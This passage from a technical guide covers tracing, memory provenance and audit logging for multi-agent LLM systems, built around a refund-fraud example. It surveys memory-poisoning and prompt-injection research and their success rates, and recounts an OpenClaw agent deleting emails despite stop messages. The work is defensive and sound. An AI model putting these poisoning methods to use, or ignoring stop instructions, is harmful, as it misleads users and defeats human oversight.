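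If the context gets lost, nothing fails visibly. The payments agent starts a new trace, and the team has two traces that each look complete, one showing an approval that apparently led to nothing and the other a payment that nobody seems to have requested. Investigators must then match them by order number and time, which is slow, and they have to guess when a customer has two refunds of the same amount. It is worse when a worker process keeps the context of its previous job, because the payment then appears under another customer's request and there is no gap to show that something is missing.

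Teams can test for both faults before an incident by sending a few requests at once, each with a distinctive order number, through every handoff and queue. They then check that each order's spans form one tree or a set of linked trees, with no other order's spans among them. It also makes sense to start a new trace wherever requests arrive from the public, because a `traceparent` value is only text, and an outsider who can choose it can attach a request to someone else's trace.

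### OpenTelemetry's vocabulary and its unfinished state

Shared identifiers link spans, but a search across them works only if different frameworks use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry calls its agreed names semantic conventions. Under its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an agent span records the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier if the software has one. A model-call span has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response. The second field can help a team notice that a supplier has changed a model without notice, but only if the supplier also changed the model's name.

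The workflow span at the top of the refund trace is a recent addition. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists it among the changes in version 1.41, which also separated calls to remote agents from calls to agents in the same process. Previously, a run with several top-level agents had no standard span to group them.

These conventions are still changing. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop on their own schedule, and that the new repository had no official release as of August 21. The conventions were labeled "Development", which means that names can still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice confirms the move but gives no date, and ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* already listed the new repository on May 22. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which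 sells a gateway for AI traffic, but the advice to adopt the conventions while tracking versions doesn't depend on buying one.

The version matters because existing software may keep using an older one by design. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, tracing libraries that use version 1.36 or earlier should keep doing so by default and switch only when a user changes a setting. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If a company's policy agent uses the old name and its payments agent uses the new one, a monitor that searches for only one of these names will miss the other agent without returning an error. Teams should record the version with the telemetry and run every important query against a trace from each agent.

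MCP is moving in the same direction. Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and suggests replacing it with OpenTelemetry, or with plain error output for local servers. The old feature still works for now, so teams that rely on it have time to switch.

Teams can also translate old records into a common format. Wang, Sun and colleagues' survey found that most translators use fixed rules and need a new adapter for each unfamiliar source. A system called FOAP translates with a language model and keeps the original records. It handles changing formats better, but in its own tests, more varied records could lower the success rate. Records in a common format can still differ in meaning. One framework may record "success" when a tool returns any reply, and another only when the reply contains no error. Investigators can check the original record to find out which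 meaning applies.

### The content that default settings leave out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that tracing software should not record instructions, user messages, model outputs, or tool arguments and results unless someone turns this on. The content is off by default for good reason, since it is bulky, often contains personal data, and may fall under rules that ordinary performance data does not. But a team that installs a tracing library and keeps the default settings will get the refund trace without its last column.

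OpenTelemetry describes two alternatives to the default. A team can put the content directly on the spans, which suits test environments, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second for production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, because the team can then let many engineers see the timings but only a few read the customers' messages.

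Which content to record depends on the harm an action can do. For a refund service, the arguments and results of every tool that moves money or changes a customer's details are cheap to store and would have shown the account number. For a theft like EchoLeak, the stored content also has to include the text of the retrieved documents, because an identifier is of little use once someone has deleted the email. OpenTelemetry's format for search results requires little beyond an identifier and a relevance score for each document, and even that is opt-in.

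Cost is a serious objection to recording whole prompts. Because each prompt repeats the history so far, the stored volume grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of *n* steps produces

$$1{,}000\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 500\,n(n+1)$$

tokens of recorded prompts. For 100 steps that is 5.05 million tokens, although the run contains only 100,000 tokens of distinct text. The remedy is to store each message once and record, for each model call, an ordered list of references to the messages in its prompt. In a case like the Replit deletion, that list would also show whether the freeze instruction was still in the prompt.

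Some teams also record the model's stated reasoning. Wang, Sun and colleagues treat it as a separate type of information, and fewer logging systems keep it than keep inputs and outputs. They also describe Watson, a tool that reconstructs likely reasoning afterwards from what the agent read and wrote. The agent never produced those reconstructions, so teams should label them as inferences in the log. Even the reasoning a model writes down may not be what led to its choice.

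### Recording from inside the agent and from outside it

Most of the 16 logging approaches that Wang, Sun and colleagues compare record from inside the agent's software, through hooks in the framework or wrappers around its functions. A smaller group intercepts traffic at a boundary, such as the operating system or a gateway that all tool calls must pass through. Logging from any one of these positions misses some activity.

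| Where recording happens | What it captures well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Agent names, prompts, handoffs, stated plans | Programs that a script starts, and tools that nobody has instrumented |
| Gateway | Requests from any framework, with the credentials they use | Requests that take another route, local memory lookups, the reason for a request |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections on the machine | The task behind an action, and anything that happens on another company's servers |

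Framework recording is the only one of the three that distinguishes the payments agent from the policy agent without extra work. But it depends on the software it observes, so an attacker who takes control of the agent's process may also control what is recorded. It also misses some calls in ordinary use. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to add spans by hand for calls that automatic recording doesn't cover.

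A gateway works across frameworks and can also serve as a guardrail. Its record is complete only if agents have no other way to reach the tools, which teams can enforce by giving the credentials only to the gateway.

Recording in the operating system matters most for agents that run code. A coding agent's framework may log one call to run a script, while the operating system records each file the script opened and each program it started. These records would have helped with the Cursor flaw, which a log of commands alone could not reveal. One tool in the survey, AgentSight, uses eBPF, a Linux mechanism that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. Without changing the agent, AgentSight observes its exchange with the model at the points where programs encrypt and decrypt traffic, and its effects on the machine through the operating system's own operations.

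It is hard to tell which agent or conversation an action came from, because the operating system treats two agents in the same process as one program, and a gateway receives a request without the conversation that led to it. Teams can solve most of this at the gateway by passing the trace identifier with each request. At the operating system level, they can run each agent in its own container, an isolated environment on the machine, so that the container identifies the agent.

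Only a few of the approaches in the survey combine inside and outside recording. For a service that reaches everything through tools, like the refund system, framework spans and a gateway are probably enough. An agent that runs shell commands needs the operating system's record as well. None of the three covers activity on a supplier's machines, as in the Shadowleak demonstration against ChatGPT, so the customer has to get the supplier's records by contract.

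### Who acted, and who authorised it

A complete trace of the refund would show that the payments agent called `issue_refund` with a valid credential, but it would show no authorisation for the new account because nobody had given it. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logs record permissions much less consistently than operations. Software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to design the system to record the permission behind it. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's standard fields for a tool span included the tool's name, arguments and result, but nothing about who approved the call.

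Three facts are easy to confuse here. The credential shows what the software was able to do. A policy decision, such as the policy agent's approval, shows that some rule allowed the refund. Authorisation means that a person or organisation with the right to decide agreed to this particular action. On Friday the first two were in order, and the customer had asked for the refund, but not for payment into that account. A record attached to span 13 could keep these facts apart:

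```json
{"agent": "payments, instance 2",
 "credential": "refunds-write",
 "requested_by": "customer 8820, signed in",
 "refund_approved_by": "policy agent, rule 12, version 3",
 "account_source": "memory entry 5512",
 "account_authorised_by": null}
```

The `null` in the last line is the most useful entry in the trace. A guardrail could stop any payment where that field is empty, and an investigator would immediately know what to ask.

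The values must come from a system that can verify them. If the orchestrator fills in the last field itself, it may write "customer" because the fraudster said so in an email. The sign-in service should supply the customer's identity, and changing the payout account should require a confirmation that the agent can't produce. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe an approach by Mishra and colleagues in which a shared gateway records authorisation as tasks pass between agents and outside tools. The gateway would also help with a confused deputy, such as the orchestrator that received a coding assistant's powerful token, because it could check whether the agent using a credential was the one meant to hold it.

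A customer who authorises a refund hasn't authorised every action that three agents might take to provide it. The record therefore needs to include the limits of the original request, here one order and 240 euros, and each agent should pass on those limits or narrower ones when it hands off the task. Without them, a log can show that every agent was acting for the customer but not that one of them did more than the customer asked for.

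### Why random sampling loses rare attacks

Many teams reduce storage costs by keeping a random sample of traces. A 5% sample of 100,000 runs still contains 5,000 runs, which is enough to measure typical delays or costs. But it has a 95% chance of missing any given run, so it is a poor way to find a single attack. The refund fraud is even harder to catch because it spans two traces, Monday's and Friday's. If the system samples each one independently, the chance of keeping both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.

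Repetition helps the defender. If an attacker succeeds in *n* runs, the chance of keeping at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

which passes 50% at 14 runs and 90% at 45. But most of those customers would have lost their money by then, and a stored trace is useful only if someone looks at it.

The timing of the sampling decision also matters. Head sampling, which uses the fewest resources, decides when the run starts, before anyone knows what the agent will do. It passes the decision on in the flag at the end of `traceparent`, so that every service keeps or drops the same runs. Tail sampling holds all the spans until the run ends and then decides. Teams commonly use it to keep every run that was slow or produced an error, but that rule would have dropped both refund traces because neither contained an error.

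A better rule for security is to keep every run that took a consequential action, meaning one that paid money, deleted data, changed a permission or wrote to long-term memory. This would keep Monday's trace because of the memory entry and Friday's because of the payment. Tail sampling can still fail when an action is delayed. If a refund waits in a queue until midnight, the system may already have discarded the record of that afternoon's approval. The safest course is to record all consequential actions in a separate, unsampled log and sample only the ordinary performance data.

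OpenTelemetry's conventions allow a function that uploads prompts and outputs to separate storage, and recommend that tracing software call it whether or not the sampler keeps the span. A team could then retain all the content but only a fraction of the spans. It should store the trace identifier with each piece of content, or it may have no way to put the prompts in order.

### Redaction and access

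Recording more content gives attackers another place to find sensitive data. Prompts can contain passwords, home addresses and medical details, and tracing copies them into a system that many engineers can search. When a token with broad permissions leaks into an orchestrator's context, for example, full recording also puts it in the log. The team then has to revoke the token, because deleting it from the log doesn't help if someone has already copied it.

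Redaction works best before the data leaves the agent's process. OpenTelemetry's upload function can change the content before the software records it. Fixed patterns catch many access keys because keys tend to have a recognizable format, but the patterns are much less reliable for names or for a customer's description of an illness. Redaction can also destroy evidence, since deleting all account numbers from the refund traces would protect the customer but hide the fraud.

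A keyed code avoids much of that conflict. The software combines the account number with a secret key and stores the resulting code, which is the same each time the account appears. An investigator can then see that Monday's new account is the one that received Friday's money, without learning the number. The key is essential because if the software only hashed the last four digits, anyone could recover them in a fraction of a second by trying all 10,000 possibilities. Even with a key, the codes remain personal data under EU law, because whoever holds the key can connect them to a person.

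OpenTelemetry permits shortening long messages to save space, but this can hide an attack. If an attacker puts an instruction at the end of a long email, the agent will still read it, but the shortened log will omit it. Storing a hash of the full message with the shortened version at least makes it possible to detect that something is missing.

Teams should limit both agents' and people's access to the log. Agents should be able to add records but not change or delete them, since an agent with shell access could otherwise erase the evidence of its own actions, whether or not an attacker was behind them. Engineers who tune response times rarely need to read customers' messages, and the system should record who reads them. Stored content may include an attacker's instructions, which a language model used to search the traces might follow.

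Identifiers also need careful handling. Trace Context has a companion format called baggage, which carries extra values to every service that handles a request. Baggage is convenient for passing on a customer number, but it may also send that number to servers that other companies run. Model Context Protocol's only guidance on this is that trace data may include identifiers and that existing data-handling rules apply.

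### A chain of three records

Even with strict limits, someone has to administer the log, and that person could edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing even one letter of the text gives a different code. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. In a chain, each record's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the record before it:

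$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\Vert\, r_k)$$

Here *r* is the record, *h* is its hash, and the double bar means the software joins the two texts before hashing them. The refund fraud might leave these three records. The hashes are only for illustration, since the common SHA-256 function produces hashes of 64 digits.

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: orchestrator saves account ending 7731, source: email | 0000 | 9c1e |
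| 2 | Friday: policy agent approves 240 euros for order 4471 | 9c1e | 47ab |
| 3 | Friday: payments agent pays 240 euros to account ending 7731 | 47ab | e052 |

Suppose an employee who helped the fraudster changes "source: email" in the first record to "source: customer's signed-in account". That record's hash becomes, say, 5d70. The second record still contains 9c1e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

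The employee could recalculate all three hashes almost instantly, so the chain protects the log only if someone else holds a recent hash. If the system sends e052 to a separate organisation on Friday evening, later changes to any of the three records will produce a different final hash. Changes made before then will go unnoticed, so longer intervals between deposits leave the log exposed for longer. The same applies to deleting the newest records, because a chain that ends early is still valid.

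An intact hash chain does not prove that the records are true or that the log is complete. If the orchestrator had falsely written "customer verified" on Monday, the chain would have preserved that record. When Microsoft's agent-building tool failed to log some administrative changes in 2025, a hash chain over its log would have passed every check, because the missing events never entered it. The chain also doesn't identify who wrote a record. That requires a digital signature, which shows only which key signed the record.

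A customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased, but removing a record from the middle of the chain breaks it. Teams can avoid this by storing the customer's message separately and putting only its hash in the chain, calculated with a random value that they store next to the message. If they later delete the message and the random value, the chain can still be verified, and nobody can confirm a guess about what the message contained.

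### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this recording a legal duty. The Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains, and its logging rules apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain uses in fields such as employment and education, as well as AI that forms part of some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but a shop's refund agent probably would not. The shop would still have to follow data protection law.

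Three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 concerns the system's design. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it operates.
- Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system and market it or put it into use under their own name. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.
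- Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. They must monitor its operation and keep the logs under their control, with the same six-month minimum.

A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer. When one company supplies the agent and another runs it, the phrase "under their control" matters because each may hold only part of a trace. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

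None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley, a law firm. According to Garrigues, another law firm, the obligations now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in employment and education, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

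The articles set no technical format and don't mention spans, full prompts or hash chains. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A log with no content might therefore satisfy an inexperienced auditor, but it would be hard to argue that it helps to identify risks if reviewers can't use it to tell a fraudulent refund from an honest one. The six-month minimum is also short for systems with memory. If an agent first uses a false memory entry in the seventh month, the only record of where the entry came from may already have been deleted.

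## Memory and session state: following information across time

A memory entry can outlast the trace of the run that wrote it, so the entry itself has to include a record of where it came from. To decide which stored text needs this record, a team has to distinguish four places where an agent system keeps information.

| Place | Who puts text there | How long it lasts | Example from the refund service |
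|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The software around the model | One model call | The prompt that the payments agent reads |
| Session state | The agents and the software around them | One conversation | The order number and the next step |
| Memory | The agents, from what they read and do | Until something deletes it | The customer's payout account |
| Document store | People or other software | Until someone replaces it | The shop's refund policy |

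Memory and document stores are easy to confuse because agents search both in similar ways. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) distinguishes them by authorship, since an agent writes its memory but only reads a document store. The file format doesn't matter. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, can keep its memory in an ordinary text file, which counts as memory because the agent adds to it and later sessions read it. A summary that replaces part of a long conversation is session state, but it becomes memory if the system saves it for the next conversation.

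Security also depends on who writes the information. An attacker may be able to change the agent's memory with one sentence in an email, whereas changing the shop's refund policy requires access to the people or software that publish it.

### What to record during an entry's life

| Stage | What happens to the account number | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A model picks out the statements in Monday's email that seem worth keeping | The original message and the extracted text |
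| Writing | The system stores the statement under the customer's number | Source, author, time and the run's trace identifier |
| Updating | A later run changes the entry or merges it with another | The new version number, the old text and the run responsible |
| Retrieval | Friday's search returns the entry to the payments agent | The query, the entries and versions returned, and the run that read them |
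| Use | The agent copies the account number into a tool call | Which entry supplied the argument |
| Deletion | A person, a rule or an agent removes the entry | Who removed it, when, and which other entries depend on it |

Extracting a memory from a document can turn a true statement into a false one. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) describes a supplier's document with a payment procedure that is valid only until June 30. An agent reads it in May and saves the payment details without the expiry date. On July 13 it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. An investigator who has only the stored entry can't tell that a date is missing, so the system needs to keep the original document too.

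Teams need to record what a memory search returns as well as what the memory contains, because an agent may never see the stored text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the memory system Graphiti had stored an attacker's text word for word. The search returned only short facts derived from the stored record, and the attacker's text wasn't among them.

The source is the easiest detail to lose. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a comparison with people, who can remember a claim while misremembering who made it. In the same way, an outsider's claim can reappear in an agent's memory as the agent's own experience. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that stores four facts with every entry: the agent that created it, the interface it came through, the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of later changes.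 For the refund, those fields would identify the orchestrator, which wrote the entry in good faith. The useful fact is the email, so a fuller record might look like this:

```json
{"entry": 5512, "version": 1,
 "text": "Pay refunds into the account ending 7731",
 "customer": "8820",
 "written_by": "orchestrator, instance 1",
 "written_at": "Monday 10:42",
 "write_trace": "a91c...",
 "source": "email 90317, sender not verified",
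 "derived_from": [],
 "expires": null}
```

The list of runs that read the entry belongs in a separate log, because otherwise every read would change the entry.

### From Friday's payment back to Monday's email

More detail in Friday's trace wouldn't explain the fraud, because the decision to trust the email was made during Monday's run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes such a memory write as the point where an attack on a single run becomes a long-term provenance problem.

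With the record above, an investigator can get from the payment to the email in three steps. The retrieval log shows that Friday's run read version 1 of entry 5512. The entry gives the identifier of Monday's trace. That trace contains the email and shows that nobody confirmed the sender. Without the identifiers, the investigator would have to search old logs for "7731" and hope that no model had rephrased the text.

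Teams can also trace forward through the same records. A search for every run that read entry 5512 finds the other payments at risk, and a search for every entry written from the same sender's emails may find other victims.

Friday's run may also have written its own memory, such as "refund for order 4471 paid into the account ending 7731, customer satisfied". If so, the false account now appears in two entries, and the second looks like a precedent from a successful refund. Deleting the first leaves the second in place. Yang and colleagues found this kind of spread in all five memory systems they tested. In one, A-MEM, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved an attacker's text retrieved at least one copy that a later run had written. The `derived_from` field is meant to catch such copies.

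### MemTrace: locating the operation that went wrong

In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model can trace a wrong answer back to the memory operation that caused it. They added recording statements to the code of each memory system, so that a run produces a graph whose nodes are variables and operations. Variables are pieces of information such as messages, memory entries and prompts. Operations read some variables and produce others. When an operation changes a memory entry, the graph adds the new version and keeps the old one, so an investigator can see what the entry contained before the update.

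The target is the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation qualifies if it is faulty, everything upstream of it worked correctly, and correcting its output would have led to the right answer, assuming that every later step then worked properly. If *D* is the set of operations that qualify and *t* is the time of each, the target is

$$o^* = \arg\min_{o \in D} t_o$$

To build a test set, Deng and colleagues ran four systems on conversations from three public data sets. The systems were a plain long context, a searchable store of raw messages, and two products that extract and manage memories, Mem0 and EverMemOS. They collected 1,514 errors and labeled 160 of them, 40 per system. Three annotators judged each case independently and discussed those without a majority. They also set aside 67 cases in which the data set's question or answer was wrong. The graphs averaged more than 2,200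 nodes.

MemTrace starts from the question and the correct answer, searches for the original messages most likely to contain the needed facts, and follows those facts downstream one operation at a time. A variant, MemTrace-OBS, instead searches a simplified list of all the operations by keyword. The baseline, All-at-Once, reads the log as one flat text. With GPT-5.4 as the investigating model, the results were:

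| Method | Correct error type | Correct operation | Tokens per case | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 51.9% | 18.8% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
| MemTrace | 54.4% | 38.1% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |
| MemTrace-OBS | 53.8% | 46.3% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |

The graph helped most when the error came early. On Mem0, where many errors arise while the system builds its memories, MemTrace found the right operation in 59% of cases, compared with 5% for the flat log. On EverMemOS, where most errors occur during retrieval or answering, MemTrace's accuracy was only 7.5%, lower than either alternative. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, no method exceeded 15% overall. Supplying a description of the system and the messages that contained the relevant facts raised MemTrace's accuracy with GPT-5.4 from 44% to 58% on the three systems other than the long-context one.

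These diagnoses are wrong too often to close an investigation, but they can still guide repairs. Deng and colleagues used them to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and after three rounds Mem0's score on one data set rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7%.

MemTrace sorts system errors into extraction, update, deletion, retrieval and response. These categories don't explain the refund, because all of those steps worked on Monday and Friday. The system correctly extracted a lie, stored it, retrieved it and used it. A security team needs to add a category for statements that the system accepted from someone with no right to make them. MemTrace also has to start from the correct answer, which a shop may not have until the customer complains.

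### Memory poisoning from the defender's side

Memory poisoning means getting a false or malicious entry into an agent's memory so that the agent acts on it later. The assumptions behind an attack matter more to a defender than its reported success rate, because making one assumption false can stop the attack.

An early demonstration, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), assumed that the attacker could write directly to the store and knew which model the system used to search it. The user's request also had to contain a trigger phrase. Under these conditions, with malicious entries making up less than 0.1% of the store, the system retrieved them in 82% of cases and the full attack succeeded in 63%. A company that controls who can write to its store would already prevent most such attacks.

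*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. An ordinary user asks questions worded so that the agent stores a false link, for example that patient A's data is now under patient B's number. The malicious records entered memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 76.8%. MINJA assumes that all users share one memory.

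Those figures fell sharply under more realistic conditions. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA on an agent for medical records. When the agent used GPT-4o-mini and its memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials. Success fell to about 7% when the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the same patient. It rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three and the attacker planted more records. The test used a single pair of patient numbers and small, older models.

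Attackers can plant text in an agent's memory even when it already holds many entries. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked office assistants whose memories covered a five-day working week. They used emails and calendar invitations, and had no access to the agent or its memory. Across five memory designs and four models, the planted text entered memory in about 98% of trials and changed the agent's behavior in about 60%. The existing entries probably gave little protection because the planted text was worded to match the request it was meant to affect, so the search ranked it highly. A customer's payout account is vulnerable in the same way, because the agent needs only one entry to look it up.

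Their messages also resembled Monday's email. Some gave orders, while others stated a false fact, such as a colleague's new address. When Torres and colleagues asked a language model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the orders but only 6% of the false facts. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would probably have let the fraudster's new bank account through.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect on later tasks. They added an attacker's text to one tool result and then gave the agent ordinary work. The share of later tasks affected is the product of two rates:

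$$P(\text{affected}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Multiplying the two rates gives 21% of later tasks for A-MEM (90% × 23%) and 8% for Graphiti (33% × 23%). Nearly all the difference came from the first rate, which is how often the search returned the text. The second rate could change much more when another model refined the text for each memory system. In a system called Letta, it rose from 24% to 64%.

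When they filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system. But in the worst system, 45% of the runs still contained at least one affected task, and one affected task is enough to misdirect a payment. The ranking of the systems also changed. Letta, which had been among the most vulnerable, now showed no effect, so a team can't choose a safe memory product from a test on an empty store. Similarly, Chen, Xie and colleagues tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory and model and found that no memory system was consistently safer.

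Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal that an agent is vulnerable to memory poisoning. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly with clean memories, but poisoned entries shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's goal. Poisoned entries from other agents or tool results did more damage than those from users, which is a particular concern in multi-agent systems.

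### Three failures without an attacker

On May 1, 2025, the work-management company Asana released an MCP server that let chat assistants reach its customers' projects. A bug in the server could show one organisation's data to users in another. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana found the bug on June 4, took the server offline the same day, and notified customers on June 16. Asana reported no attack and no sign that anyone had viewed the exposed data. Nudge Security says about 1,000 customers were affected and that the data at risk included comments and uploaded files.

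A shared agent memory can fail in the same way as the connector did. To test for this, a team can create two fictional customers, store a distinctive string for each, and have both customers' agents simultaneously request everything they can find. If either string appears in the other customer's results, isolation has failed, even if the agent's final answer omits it. In production, a monitor can compare the customer who made each request with the owner of every record returned. This check can miss a leak if the software has assigned a record to the wrong owner, so the test with planted strings is worth repeating after each release.

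**A summary that drops an instruction.** In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation into a summary, and the agent "lost my original instruction", according to Yue's account, which Willison reproduces. It began deleting emails and continued despite three messages telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it manually.

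Reports differ on the damage. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, Goldman (2026) reports that the whole inbox was deleted, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete. The cause is also uncertain. Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive but wondered whether one had remained, according to a quote in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the stop messages had no effect. As in the Replit case, the recorded prompts would show whether the agent overstepped or the software was at fault. In this case, the software may have held back the stop messages.

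Yue's trial on the small inbox couldn't have found the problem because it never triggered compaction. A useful test gives the agent a restriction, fills the conversation until the software has compacted it at least once, and then presents a task that encourages the agent to break the restriction. The team should check the compacted prompt as well as the agent's actions, since the agent may comply by chance even if the summary dropped the restriction. Summaries vary, so a single success is weak evidence. If the restriction survived in sixty out of sixty trials, a loss rate above 5% would be unlikely, because at a 5% loss rate the chance of that result is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%.

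Copying the restriction back into the prompt after every compaction reduces the risk. Making the deletion tool itself require a person's approval is stronger protection. TechBriefly reports that after the incident, Yue's agent saved to its memory a rule against bulk email operations without approval. This offers limited protection, since the rule works only if a later session retrieves it and the model follows it.

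**One agent can overwrite another's change to shared state, which software engineers call a lost update.** Suppose a policy agent and an address agent both read version 7 of a customer's record. The policy agent adds "refund for order 4471 paid" and saves version 8. The address agent then saves its copy as version 9, with the customer's new address but without the refund note. The next agent finds no refund on record and pays it again. Each agent's trace looks correct because each made a sensible change to the record it had read.

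The usual remedy is to have the store accept a change only if it was based on the record's current version. The address agent's save would fail, and the agent would have to read version 8 and try again. To test this, a team can pause both agents after they read the record, let them save in either order, and check that both changes survive. The version check doesn't catch contradictory statements that the agents write in two separate entries, so a team also needs to search for entries that disagree about the same fact.

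### What the remedies cost

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that saving and retrieving information freely helps an agent do better on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

**Isolation** gives each customer a separate memory. It removes the sharing that MINJA depends on, unless the attacker takes over the victim's account, but it also stops agents from using one customer's case to help another. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues note that hospital staff share a memory because one person's queries help the others. A shop could keep facts about customers separate and share only general lessons that a person has approved. Isolation wouldn't have stopped the refund fraud, because the false information was in the right customer's memory.

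**Expiry** would have prevented the July payment to an obsolete account if the system had kept the date. It is less reliable against poisoning. In tests with mixed tasks, Yang and colleagues found that the attacker's influence faded over time in four memory systems, but in Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Deleting old entries also makes honest customers repeat themselves. The shop could keep a payout account number but require the customer to confirm it again before a payment. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* suggests a related guardrail that checks whether a retrieved record is still valid before the agent sees it.

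**Trust labels** work better when they depend on where an entry came from than on how it reads. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had models score entries mainly on their content and apparent safety. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with perfect scores, and 54 of them were malicious. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) instead caps an entry's trust at its source's trust and applies the same cap to anything derived from that entry. Under that rule, Friday's note about a successful refund would be trusted no more than Monday's email.

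A shop gets nearly all its useful information from outsiders. On Torres and colleagues' scale, the user scores 1.0, a client 0.3 and an unknown outsider 0, so a shop that refused to store anything below 0.5 would forget its customers' delivery preferences. Storing such entries but limiting what they can do would be more sensible. An unverified email could then affect the greeting in a reply but not where a payment goes.

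**Review of writes** has the best experimental support. Torres and colleagues had a language model check each candidate entry for possible harm, source and contradictions, then screen entries again at retrieval. Together the two checks cut the average success rate of their attack from about 60% to below 12%, except with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 20%. For the stronger models, answer quality fell only slightly, mostly by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama admitted 77% of the malicious entries under the strictest policy and blocked many legitimate ones under the simplest. Even a 12% success rate is too high for bank details, which the customer still needs to confirm.

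**Rollback** repairs a memory after the team has found a bad entry. Teams can't rely on an agent to do this itself. Chen, Xie and colleagues asked agents to clean up their own poisoned memories, and 86% of the attempts removed the malicious content, but only 56% also kept every legitimate entry that had to survive. This rate of complete success depended heavily on the combination of software, ranging from 21% to 93% with A-MEM as the memory.

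Recording where each memory entry came from makes the repair more precise. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven recovery procedures, and removing entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic procedure could handle a malicious instruction inside an otherwise legitimate entry from a trusted source, so the system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

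*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also repairs what a bad entry has affected. The method follows the recorded links from the entry to every claim, action and later memory that depended on it. It keeps anything that an independent source supports, deletes the bad entry, quarantines unsupported memories derived from it, and reruns only the steps needed for a corrected answer. It recovered the right answer in 85.3% of 150 constructed cases, compared with 77.3% for repair directed by a language model, and kept every legitimate memory. But the original error later returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the broader repair. A team that uses the narrower method should therefore repeat the failed request against the repaired memory before putting the agent back into use.

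The method depends on links the system recorded while running. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites the same conclusion from the survey of memory security, that defences "cannot be retrofitted at retrieval or execution time alone". For the refund service, rollback would remove the false account and the note that treated it as a precedent, but it wouldn't recover the 240 euros.

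## Evaluation: measuring whether agents do their work reliably

Suppose the shop deletes the fraudster's account from memory and repeats Friday's refund, and the money now reaches the customer. The system can evidently handle the case, but runs vary by chance, so one success is weak evidence that the next refund will work. To find out how often refunds succeed, the team needs repeated tests and a clear rule for what counts as success.

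### What a test consists of

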